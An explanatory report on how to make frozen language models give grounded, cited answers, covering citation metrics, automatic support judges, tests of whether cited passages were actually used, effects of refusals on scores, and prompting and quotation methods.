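# Adapting a frozen language model at test time for grounded, cited answers: methods, costs and reliability

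## What a grounded answer is and what can be changed without retraining

A large language model generates text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Without documents, it can only answer a factual question from what it learned in training, which researchers call its parametric knowledge. That knowledge stops at some date, leaves out private documents and is wrong in places, and a reader cannot trace a statement to its source. The usual remedy is grounding, in which a developer supplies documents with the question and instructs the model to base its answer on them and cite them.

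Fine-tuning, which is further training before deployment, can make a model better at giving grounded answers. Many organisations cannot do it because they rent a model from a company that only lets them send and receive text, and others would rather not pay for it. Both groups have a frozen model, meaning one whose stored numbers stay as deployed. They can still use test-time adaptation, which in the broad sense means any change made while the model is in use to improve its answers.

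Grounded answers already reach more than 2 billion users through Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries with links that appear above its search results, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Like most systems that give grounded answers, AI Overviews resemble retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages for a question and places them in the model's prompt (its input text).

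### From question to cited answer

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a standard test for answers with citations. One example in the paper is the question "When did the US break away from England?"

The first step is to retrieve passages that may contain the answer. Gao and colleagues split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. A retriever, which is a separate search program, converted the question and every passage into lists of numbers and ranked the passages by how close their numbers were to the question's. In the basic set-up, the top five passages went into the prompt, because the version of ChatGPT being tested could process only about 4,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. On ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions that includes this one, the top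 five passages contained only 56.8% of the answers sought, while the top hundred contained 78.4%.

The prompt then contains an instruction to answer accurately and with citations, two worked examples, the five passages with their numbers and titles, and finally the question.

Generation runs one token at a time. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these through a long stack of calculations. Training has fixed the numbers that govern the calculations, often billions of them, and these are the weights. The intermediate results for this particular prompt are the activations. At the end of the stack comes a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next. In symbols, the token *y*ₜ at position *t* comes from the distribution

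*p*(*y*ₜ | instruction, passages, question, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁ ; *θ*)

where *θ* stands for the weights. Everything before the semicolon can differ from one question to the next. In a frozen model *θ* does not.

ALCE's sample answer cites two passages for the US declaring independence on July 2, 1776, and a third for the Treaty of Paris on September 3, 1783. The model generates these citation markers the same way it generates words. Each passage number is a token with a probability, so the model can place it after a sentence that the passage does not support. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) also point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, their survey of 134 papers, that a RAG system does not cite sources unless someone makes it do so. The passages and the model's weights both affect every token's probability, and the finished sentence does not show which of them determined it. The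 date of American independence probably appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, and the model could produce it without any passages.

Some systems use that ability to answer first and then search for sources to attach. Of the survey's 126 approaches that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve before writing and 18% afterwards. Most of the rest work with documents the user supplies, so they need no search.

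### Scoring the citations

A claim is one checkable statement in an answer, usually a sentence. An answer is grounded if identified passages support its claims. Much of the field defines "support" using a test from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A passage P supports a sentence s if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". The test allows some inference. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out. A rater first has to interpret the sentence in context, because "He was 25 years old" doesn't specify who "he" was or when.

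Two measures build on this test. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to supporting their claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined both for human raters a month before ALCE, where people often encounter them. It tested four commercial search products of early 2023 and found average recall of 51.5% and average precision of 74.5%.

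ALCE's contribution was to automate the scoring. It replaces the human rater with an entailment model, also known as a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text supports another. Write φ(passages, sentence) = 1 if the model finds support and 0 if it does not. Then:

- A sentence has recall 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages joined together, sentence) = 1. Otherwise it has recall 0.
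- A citation is irrelevant if φ(that passage alone, sentence) = 0 and the sentence's other citations still give φ = 1 without it.
- A citation has precision 1 if its sentence has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it has precision 0.

Recall is the average score over an answer's sentences, and precision is the average score over its citations. Here is an invented four-sentence answer to the independence question, with five retrieved passages lettered A to E. It is missing one citation and has one irrelevant citation.

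| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress voted for independence on July 2, 1776. | A | 1 | A |
| Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776. | B, D (D is about Africa) | 1 | B |
| The last major battle of the war ended at Yorktown in October 1781. | none | 0 | none |
| The Treaty of Paris, signed on September 3, 1783, recognised American independence. | C (the date), E (the terms) | 1 | C, E |

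Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/5, or 80%. The Yorktown sentence is true, and one of the five passages might support it, but it scores zero because it has no citation. C and E each support half of the last sentence, and both count because the sentence would be unsupported without either one. If the model had left out E, the sentence would fail and C would no longer count, so recall and precision would both drop to 2/4.

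The automatic rule has a flaw when sources overlap. Suppose the last sentence also cites a passage F, which repeats the signing date. ALCE now marks C as irrelevant because E and F suffice without it, and F as irrelevant because C and E suffice. Precision falls to 3/6, or 50%. In the human version of the rule used by Liu and colleagues, a partly supporting citation counts if the citations together fully support the sentence and no single one does so alone. C, E and F therefore all count, and precision is 5/6, or 83%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem with partial support. When they compared their scorer with human raters, the raters had accepted about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant. It is therefore worth checking the citations by hand before trying to improve a low automatic precision score.

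High citation scores mean little unless someone also measures whether the answer is correct and complete. Gao and colleagues tried returning the top passage as the answer, with a citation to itself. This scored 99.4% on both citation measures but read badly. Returning only the passage's first two sentences scored 98.7%, but gave fewer than half as many of the correct answers as ChatGPT did. Citation scores also don't show whether a citation is faithful, meaning that the model relied on the passage it cites.

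### True answers without support, and false ones with it

Rashkin and colleagues state that their test does not measure whether a statement is true, and that source quality needs a separate measure. In practice, statements are often true but unsupported by the source, or supported but false.

ALCE gives a clear example of answers that are true but ungrounded. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer without any passages, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On ASQA, these answers were nearly as correct as those written from passages (they contained 38.3% of the expected short answers, against 40.4%), but their citation recall was 26.7%, against 73.6%. On open-ended "why" and "how" questions from Reddit, the answers written without passages covered more of the expected claims (18.6% against 12.0%), but their citation recall was 15.5%. Gao and colleagues read the outputs and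 found many correct sentences that weren't similar enough to any retrieved passage to be matched with one.

The same thing happens in products. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes a check of 1,609 AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Some 91% contained the right answer, but this included 52% with at least one unsupported claim and only 39% with support for every claim. On 158 questions that Oumi ran both before and after Google moved to a newer model, Gemini 3, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. So a better model can give more correct answers with worse grounding, though 158 questions is a small sample.

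Oumi, which sells models that check claims, reported that a third of individual claims lacked support. Xu and colleagues split their overviews into 98,020 claims and found 11.0% unsupported. At least two differences in method could explain much of the gap. Oumi compared claims with the particular text fragments that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues collected the full content of each cited page. Oumi also used deliberately difficult questions, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches. Of the 11.0%, about 4 percentage points were claims that conflicted with the cited page, and about 7 were claims that the retrievable text did not address.

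Conversely, an answer can be well supported but false if its source is false. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a page on his own website claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. An answer that restates his page and links to it would get perfect scores for recall and precision. Better grounding does not prevent this kind of error. Using more credible sources may do little to improve grounding, since Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of cited sites was largely independent of how well claims were supported.

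An answer can also fail on both counts when search finds the right page but the step after it goes wrong. A user asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint from the *New York Times*.

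### What can change, and the access it takes

We can sort the options using the formula for the next token. A developer can change the text the model conditions on (the terms before the semicolon), modify the model's computation or the resulting probabilities, revise the text after it is generated, or temporarily change the parameters *θ*.

| What changes | In practice | What stays fixed | Access needed |
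|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | New instructions or worked examples; passages reordered or summarised | Weights; the passages found | Text-only interface |
| Search | Reworded queries, more passages, a second search after a first draft | Weights; the instructions | Text-only interface, plus control of the search system |
| Token probabilities | Raising or lowering candidate tokens before the software picks one | Weights, prompt and passages | Token probabilities at each step, and a way to alter them |
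| Activations | Adding to or replacing intermediate numbers while the model runs | Stored weights, prompt and passages | Full weights |
| Draft answer | Choosing among several drafts, cutting unsupported claims, correcting citations | Weights; usually the passages | Text-only interface, often plus an entailment model |
| Weights for one query | A few training steps on the retrieved passages, then a return to the original weights | The deployed copy of the weights; prompt and passages | Full weights, and memory for training |

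What someone can change depends largely on their access to the model. Customers of a commercial model can generally use the methods in the three text-only rows. Some providers also return probabilities, but often only for the few most likely tokens, which is enough to estimate the model's confidence but not to reshape the whole distribution. The methods that need full weights are available to people who run a downloadable model on their own machines and to the companies that own closed models.

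The choice among the remaining rows depends on where the answer goes wrong. An experiment in ALCE separates failures of search from failures to use the passages found. Gao and colleagues imitated a much better search by using the answer key to pick the five most useful of the top hundred passages for each ASQA question. The share of expected answers present in the prompt rose from 56.8% to 78.4%, but the share that ChatGPT stated rose only from 40.4% to 48.9%, and citation recall only from 73.6% to 74.5%. Better search would therefore have given that model somewhat more correct answers but almost no improvement in citation. The model dates from March 2023 and current models use long prompts far better, so the numbers will not carry over, but the experiment is easy to repeat on any system with an answer key.

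Choosing among several answers improved the citations more. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, which raised average recall on ASQA from 73.6% to 84.8% with the same model, prompt and passages. Some of that gain came from using the same measure to select the answers and to score them. On a smaller sample that people also judged, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points and the human score by 4.6.

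### Two meanings of "test-time adaptation"

The term "test-time adaptation" refers to quite different methods in the literature. In much of machine learning, it means updating a model's weights on unlabelled test data. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this sense to computer vision, where a classifier given images unlike those it trained on adjusts some of its weights to make its predictions more confident. *Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to RAG with TTARAG, a method that trains the model briefly on the retrieved passages and starts again from the original weights each time.

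*Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues at Google, 2023) uses the same term for a loop of searching and rewriting. In its system, AGREE, the model answers, identifies which of its claims lack support, and receives new passages for them. The weights do not change during this loop, but the researchers had already fine-tuned the model to cite passages and flag its unsupported claims. A team that cannot fine-tune therefore cannot reproduce AGREE as published, and comparing the full system with a prompted model measures the combined effect of training and searching.

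Neither of these adapts a model while leaving it wholly untouched. The method of Zheng and colleagues comes closer. It never alters the weights and needs no documents. The model produces several answers to a question, contrasts a better one with a worse one, and writes a rule about what to do and what to avoid, which later prompts then include. They tested it on reasoning and open-ended tasks, without citations. But the store of rules grows with every question, so two users who ask the same thing a week apart may get different answers from identical weights. Anyone auditing one of those answers needs the rules as they stood on that day as well as the version of the model.

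## Measuring support, source use and refusals

Before changing anything, a team needs to record how its system performs. The team should choose a fixed set of questions like those real users ask, save the passages its search returns for each one, and take four kinds of measurement. Every later comparison should use the same questions and scoring.

| Measurement | What to count | What it requires |
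|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | Expected facts that appear in the answer | An answer key |
| Citation recall and precision | Claims with full support, and citations that contribute to it | A human or automatic judge |
| Abstention rate | Questions the system declines, split by whether the passages contain the answer | Labels for which passages contain the answer |
| Source use | Citations and answers that change when someone alters the passages | Permission to edit passages and rerun the model |

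Correctness is fairly simple to score with an answer key, but scoring support takes more work because a person or a program has to check every claim against its passages.

### How automatic judges score support

An entailment model like ALCE's returns a probability of support, which software turns into a yes or a no. A language model can also judge support by following written instructions. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o one sentence and one cited passage at a time and asked it to choose full support (scored 1), partial support (0.5) or no support (0).

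One study compared GPT-4o's support labels with those of trained human judges, using answers from 45 systems to 36 open-ended questions. On 22 of the questions, the human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 56% of 6,742 sentence–passage pairs. GPT-4o labelled 18% of the pairs as having no support, while the humans labelled 35% that way. If partial support counts as half, the average support score is 53% with the human labels and 64% with GPT-4o's. A team that switched from human judges to GPT-4o between two measurements could therefore see an 11-point gain without any change in the answers.

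Much of the disagreement concerned partial support. One answer stated that Taylor Swift had become "less naive and more discerning" in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quoted a source who called her less naive but did not mention her being more discerning. GPT-4o labeled this partial support, and the human judge labeled it no support. A yes-or-no rule like ALCE's removes such disagreements because both labels count as failure. Applying this rule to the counts that Thakur and colleagues published raises agreement from 56% to about 74%. However, it also gives a sentence with one unsupported detail the same score as an invented one.

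GPT-4o also made plainer mistakes. It treated police and security specialists as the same thing, and it sometimes overlooked an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence. The human labels were unreliable too. One judge marked "no support" for a sentence about Swift and Joe Jonas both being 19, although the passage gave both ages. Another person re-judged a sample of the disagreements from those 22 questions, and agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31% of the time.

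The judges agreed more closely on whole systems. Ranking the 45 systems by GPT-4o's scores gave an order close to the order from human scores (a rank correlation of at least 0.79, where 1 means identical order). An automatic judge of this quality is more useful for comparing two versions of a system over many questions than for deciding whether a single sentence is safe to publish.

Small entailment models have a further weakness with dates and numbers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took values that appeared in both an answer and its passages, replaced them throughout the passages with false ones, and asked the question again. Sometimes the model repeated the original value, which the passage it cited now contradicted. A good judge should reject those claims, but four entailment models from the DeBERTa and RoBERTa families did no better than chance at telling them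 apart from claims that followed the edited text. In answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, one of the four gave the contradicted claims a higher average support score (0.33) than the claims that followed the edited text (0.21).

This result more likely shows that these entailment models miss changed dates. Abbas and colleagues attribute it to the model answering from memory and picking a citation that agrees with its answer. That is plausible in ordinary use, but in their experiment the citation no longer agreed with the answer after the edit. The experiment did not include larger entailment models or language-model judges, which might catch changed dates.

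### Auditing the judge by hand

Xu and colleagues' study of Google's AI Overviews gives a useful example of how to audit an automated judge. Their judge, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, sorted claims into five labels, from clearly supported to contradicted or missing from the sources. Two people then relabelled 100 of its verdicts, 20 from each label, so that rare labels got as much scrutiny as common ones. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, and once they had settled their differences, the judge matched them on 98 of the 100 and was too generous on the other two.

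This is much better than GPT-4o's 56%, though the tasks differed. The annotators worked from the references that the judge had matched to each claim, so they could also have missed a relevant page that the judge overlooked. The judge labelled 85% of all claims "clear", but the audit also covered only 20 of those and found one error. One error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. If 5% of the "clear" claims were unsupported, the overall share of unsupported claims would rise by about 4 percentage points.

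Xu and colleagues also audited the step before judging, in which a model splits an answer into claims. Across 100 overviews, only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model left out 273 facts. Claims that the splitter misses never get scored, so an audit should begin with the full answer.

A team copying this method should sample more heavily from claims labelled "supported", show its auditors the complete passages, and hide the judge's verdicts from them. In the TREC study, agreement rose to 72% on 14 other questions where the human judges could see GPT-4o's label first, and some of that rise probably came from their deferring to the label. It also helps to add claims with a deliberately changed date or number, to test whether the judge detects the error.

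### Citations to passages the model did not use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the passage was among those supplied, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Ordinary citation scores cover only the first two conditions.

Wallat and colleagues use the example question "What is the capital of Germany?" Suppose one supplied document states that the capital is Berlin and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model might read the answer in the first document and cite it. Or it might recall Berlin from training, look for a document that supports it, and cite the same one, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Both processes produce identical answers. If the model recalls Berlin and cites the nightlife document because it mentions Berlin, the citation is wrong as well as unfaithful.

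The distinction matters most when the model's memory is out of date or the document is unusual. A system that answers from memory and then cites passages that agree can score well on a test of well-known facts, but still give last year's figure when the document contains this year's.

This definition leads to two tests. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the cited passage should change the answer or its citation, and adding irrelevant material elsewhere should not change the citation. Wallat and colleagues tried the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They copied short phrases from its answers into other passages and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for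 something else. They did not measure how often the model would have cited those passages without the added phrase.

### The planting probe and its control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added that missing control. Their main version has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
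2. The researchers take four consecutive words from a cited sentence (the four with the most letters) and append them to a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. They then run the model again with the same prompt.
3. They find the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original and check whether it now cites the altered passage.

One of their questions was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article on Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4, the plot summary of a Batman television episode, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4 instead, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

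The control runs the same prompt without the planted words, and the researchers subtract its result:

attributable rate = *P*(cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version, the second term is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly, and the software always picks the most probable token, so the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim.

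The control makes a large difference when the researchers plant words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. If they count a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cites the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words the figure is 100%, because they selected passages that the answer already cited, so the high rate is not evidence of post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for this kind of passage without such a control, so their figure is hard to interpret.

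For the main version, the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

- 14.0% on NQ, a set of real search questions answered from Wikipedia (52 of 371 claims)
- 9.1% on QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers each (29 of 319)
- 14.8% on HAGRID, another Wikipedia-based set (64 of 433)
- 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses general web text and produces longer answers (25 of 864)

The prompt and scoring were the same throughout, so the fivefold spread comes from the data. A rate measured on one collection of documents therefore can't be treated as a property of the model.

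Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a moved citation could also come from the model following its instructions clumsily. The prompt required the model to answer only from the passages, and after planting, passage 4 does contain words from the claim. Khan and Bhuyan did not check flagged cases by hand to see which explanation fits. Under either explanation, a reader who follows the link finds a television plot summary when a proper source was available, so the probe detects a real defect in citing, but it is weaker evidence about where the answer came from.

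A study of a similar model's activations suggests why a few words might be enough. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other to find which ones restored or removed the citation. An important early signal came from a name, such as "Uganda", that appears in both the document and the question. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most decisive. They conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer and rely on shallow matching. Their evidence comes from one model answering short questions about single facts.

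### Whether training for correct answers improves citations

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same probe on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, using a program that rewarded the model when its final answer matched a reference. Such training might teach a model to rely on its documents. The table shows each agent's attributable rate as a percentage.

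| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was reliably better than the original model. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant, and that difference shrank in other versions of the probe. These results make sense because the reward does not penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage when its answer is correct.

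The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. On NQ, it would probably have detected a difference if training had halved the rate, but it could easily have missed a cut of a quarter. The results therefore rule out a large benefit but not a modest one. Unlike the original model, the agents were also trained on search data, and no comparison model was trained on that data without reinforcement learning.

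The researchers gave every model the same five passages and did not let the agents search, so differences in search skill did not affect the comparison. But the agents were trained to search in multiple steps, and they might cite sources differently when they choose the sources themselves.

### Changing the fact in the passage

The edit that Abbas and colleagues used to challenge entailment models also directly tests source use. A model used the passages if it reports the false value and answered from memory if it repeats the original. After they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in every passage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still answered 1037 and cited two of the edited passages. In another case, it followed the edited text and stated that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967. Because that answer is wrong even though its citations are faithful, correctness needs to be measured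 separately.

On ASQA, the ambiguous factual questions from ALCE, the model answered from memory in 8.2% of the claims the researchers could classify. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model, probably in part because larger models remember more. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 15.7%, so model family matters as well as size.

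These rates depend strongly on how the passages are edited. In an early version, the researchers changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 18.7% to 8.2%. Larger changes also raised the rate, from 4.6% when dates moved by 2 to 5 years to 16.3% when they moved by 120 to 200 years. Small changes give a fairer measure because a model is right to reject an impossible date. The largest Qwen model often gave the false value and then warned that the source looked wrong. The researchers count this as using the passage, and it may be the best response available.

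The edit works only on claims that contain a number or date found in the passages. About 70% of the ASQA answers had such a claim, but only 17% of answers to open-ended questions from Reddit did. The planting probe works on any cited sentence. Running both makes sense because planting finds citations that follow matching words, while editing finds answers that ignore the passages.

### How refusals change the scores

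A grounded system should decline to answer when its passages don't contain the answer. But most citation scores cover only the answers a system gives, so refusing more often can raise them without improving any answer. In an invented example, a system receives 100 questions and makes one claim in each answer. In the second column, it refuses 30 questions, 25 of which would have produced unsupported claims and 5 supported ones. The third column shows a different change that improves the answers themselves.

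| | Original system | Same answers, 30 refusals | Better answers, no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Supported claims | 60 | 55 | 79 |
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 15 | 21 |
| Citation recall | 60% | 79% | 79% |

The two changes produce the same recall, but one gives users 55 supported answers and the other gives them 79. The refusals have some value because users see 25 fewer unsupported claims. Whether that is worth 5 lost answers depends on the use, and the decision would differ between a medical service and a trivia app. A team can make that decision only if it reports all the counts per 100 questions asked.

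Scoring software can also make a system's score too low if it does not skip refusals. ALCE's rule gives any sentence without a citation a recall of 0, and that includes "I don't know." Counting refusals this way lowers the middle system's score from 79% to 55%.

Models vary widely in how often they refuse. Khan and Bhuyan told models to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient, and refusal rates ranged from 15% to 52%. On QAMPARI, Search-R1 refused 52% of questions and the original Qwen model 37%. Khan and Bhuyan also discarded answers that broke the one-citation rule, so on NQ only 315 of 499 questions produced usable claims from the original model and 238 from Search-R1. If Search-R1 skipped the questions whose answers were hardest to cite, its results look better than they should. Comparing two systems only on the questions both answered removes most of this problem.

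Refusal rates should also be reported separately for questions whose answers are in the passages and those whose answers are not. A refusal is correct when the passages lack the answer; otherwise it is an error that citation scores do not measure.

### Deployed systems and frontier models

The largest recent measurement of a deployed system is Xu and colleagues' study of AI Overviews, which used data from March and April 2026. News coverage that November, such as Petrova's *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (2026), reported as its main result that about one claim in nine had no support from the cited sources. Because a typical overview contains about a dozen claims, only 42% of overviews had support for every claim they made.

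The true share of unsupported claims could be lower or higher than the measured 11.0%. Xu and colleagues could not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cite them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them. But the researchers accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it. ALCE's stricter rule counts only a sentence's own citations, so it would produce the same share or a higher one.

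*The FACTS Leaderboard*, a Google benchmark from December 2025, includes a grounding test for frontier models outside a search product. Each model receives a long document and a request, and must base its whole response on the document. Judge models first reject responses that don't fulfil the request, so a model can't raise its score by saying little. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor on this test but much higher on questions answered from memory, with 76.4% against 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This resembles Oumi's finding that Google's move to Gemini 3 made answers more often correct but less well supported. All of these models now have successors, so the scores are a year-old baseline. The test measures whether the document supports the response and doesn't score citations.

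Hosted products also change over time, so a measurement taken on one day may not hold a week later. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its fact checkers annotated answers to 22 questions by hand and found that the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

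The published rates of post-rationalization come from Command R+ and from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and they may not apply to frontier models. But a customer of a closed model can run the word-planting and date-changing tests, because both require only a text interface and control of the passages. A hosted model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The planting control is then no longer zero by design, so the customer has to run the unaltered prompt several times and measure how often the citations change.

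## Asking for citations and improving the prompt

Once a team has recorded how its system performs, the cheapest thing to change is the wording of the prompt. This takes minutes, works with any model and is easy to undo. A citation prompt usually has an instruction to rely on the passages, a label for each passage, a citation format, permission to decline, and one or more worked examples. Here is a short invented prompt for a system that answers staff questions about office equipment:

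> Answer the question using only the passages below. End each sentence with the label of every passage that supports it, such as (P2) or (P1, P3). Cite only labels that appear below. If the passages do not answer the question, reply "The passages do not answer this."
>
> For example, given P1 "The canteen opens at 8 am" and P2 "The canteen closes at 3 pm, or 2 pm on Fridays", the right answer to "When does the canteen close on Fridays?" is "It closes at 2 pm on Fridays (P2)."
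>
> P1: Laptop loans last 14 days.
> P2: Staff may renew a loan once, unless a colleague has reserved the laptop.
> P3: Late returns cost £5 a day.
>
> How long can I keep a laptop?

A good answer would be "You can keep a laptop for 14 days (P1). You can renew the loan once, unless a colleague has reserved the laptop (P2)." These are typical failures:

| Answer | Problem |
|---|---|
| You can keep a laptop for 14 days. | No citation |
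| You can keep a laptop for 14 days (P3). | P3 is about late fees |
| You can keep a laptop for 14 days (P1, P2, P3). | P2 and P3 add no support |
| You can keep a laptop for 14 days (P1). Back up your files before returning it (P1). | The advice is not in the passages |
| You can keep a laptop for 14 days (P1). | Leaves out the renewal |
| The passages do not answer this. | P1 answers it |

A few lines of code can catch a missing citation or a label that doesn't exist, but catching the other failures requires an entailment model, an answer key or a person.

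OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends citation markers similar to those in its models' training data, warning that unfamiliar formats cause more errors, especially on complex tasks or when the model has little room to reason. It also recommends citing blocks of text, such as a contract paragraph, by default, because citing a whole document is imprecise and citing exact lines is harder for the model.

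Including worked examples in the prompt, known as few-shot prompting, shows the model both the format and how often to cite. ALCE's prompt contained two examples, and the AGREE paper used a prompt with examples as a baseline for its fine-tuned system. Prompting can be competitive with fine-tuning. *C²-Cite* (2026) compares the two on three sets of questions. Prompts that gave the model summaries or short extracts of the passages did especially well on QAMPARI, although a fine-tuned model had the best average. The drawback of examples is their length, since a realistic citation example needs its own passages, which the developer pays for in every request.

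### Three ways to get a quotation

A passage label still leaves the reader to find the supporting words. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, had models follow each claim with a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation from it. Their framework, FullCite, offers three ways to do this:

- **Prompting.** The instructions describe the format, and nothing enforces it.
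- **Constrained decoding.** Software tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation. At each step it blocks any token that would break the format or depart from the document's text.
- **Matching afterwards.** The model writes freely. If a quotation differs slightly from the cited document, software replaces it with the most similar span in that document.

In one of their examples, a document contained the odd phrase "culturally responsible learning environments", and the model wrote "culturally responsive" when quoting it. Constrained decoding would have rejected the answer at that word and started again. Matching afterwards found the original sentence and corrected the quotation. Constrained decoding also needs control over token probabilities, while the other two methods need only a text interface.

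Yeginbergen and colleagues tested two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the question sets ASQA, BioASQ (biomedical) and ExpertQA (32 fields). The researchers gave the models documents already known to be relevant, so the experiment did not test search. The table shows how closely the quotations matched reference evidence, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and questions | Prompting | Constrained decoding | Matching afterwards |
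|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ASQA | 12.80 | 55.11 | 61.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, BioASQ | 6.18 | 17.35 | 24.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, ExpertQA | 5.56 | 27.23 | 28.44 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ASQA | 12.42 | 29.99 | 41.80 |
| Gemma-3-12B, BioASQ | 28.84 | 20.76 | 20.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ExpertQA | 16.01 | 27.34 | 30.13 |

Matching afterwards beat prompting in five of the six comparisons, but with Gemma-3-12B on BioASQ the score fell from 28.84 to 20.90. Yeginbergen and colleagues do not explain the drop. Gemma was much better than Qwen at quoting biomedical documents from a prompt alone, so there was less room for improvement, but that would explain a small gain rather than a loss. A team would have to test the method on its own model and documents.

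The large gain on ASQA also comes partly from how both enforced methods handle invalid citations. The model retried up to three times, then declined to answer. On ASQA it declined 41.7% of questions with matching and 56.6% with constrained decoding, against 0.2% with prompting. Yeginbergen and colleagues do not state whether the evidence scores include these refusals. If they don't, and Qwen refused at the overall rate, counting each refusal as zero would lower its score with matching from 61.87 to about 36, still nearly three times its score with prompting.

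With matching, the system quoted its sources much better but answered far fewer questions. Its word overlap with the reference answers on ASQA was 15.34, down from 26.66 with prompting. The refusals alone could explain almost the whole drop, since 58% of 26.66 is 15.5.

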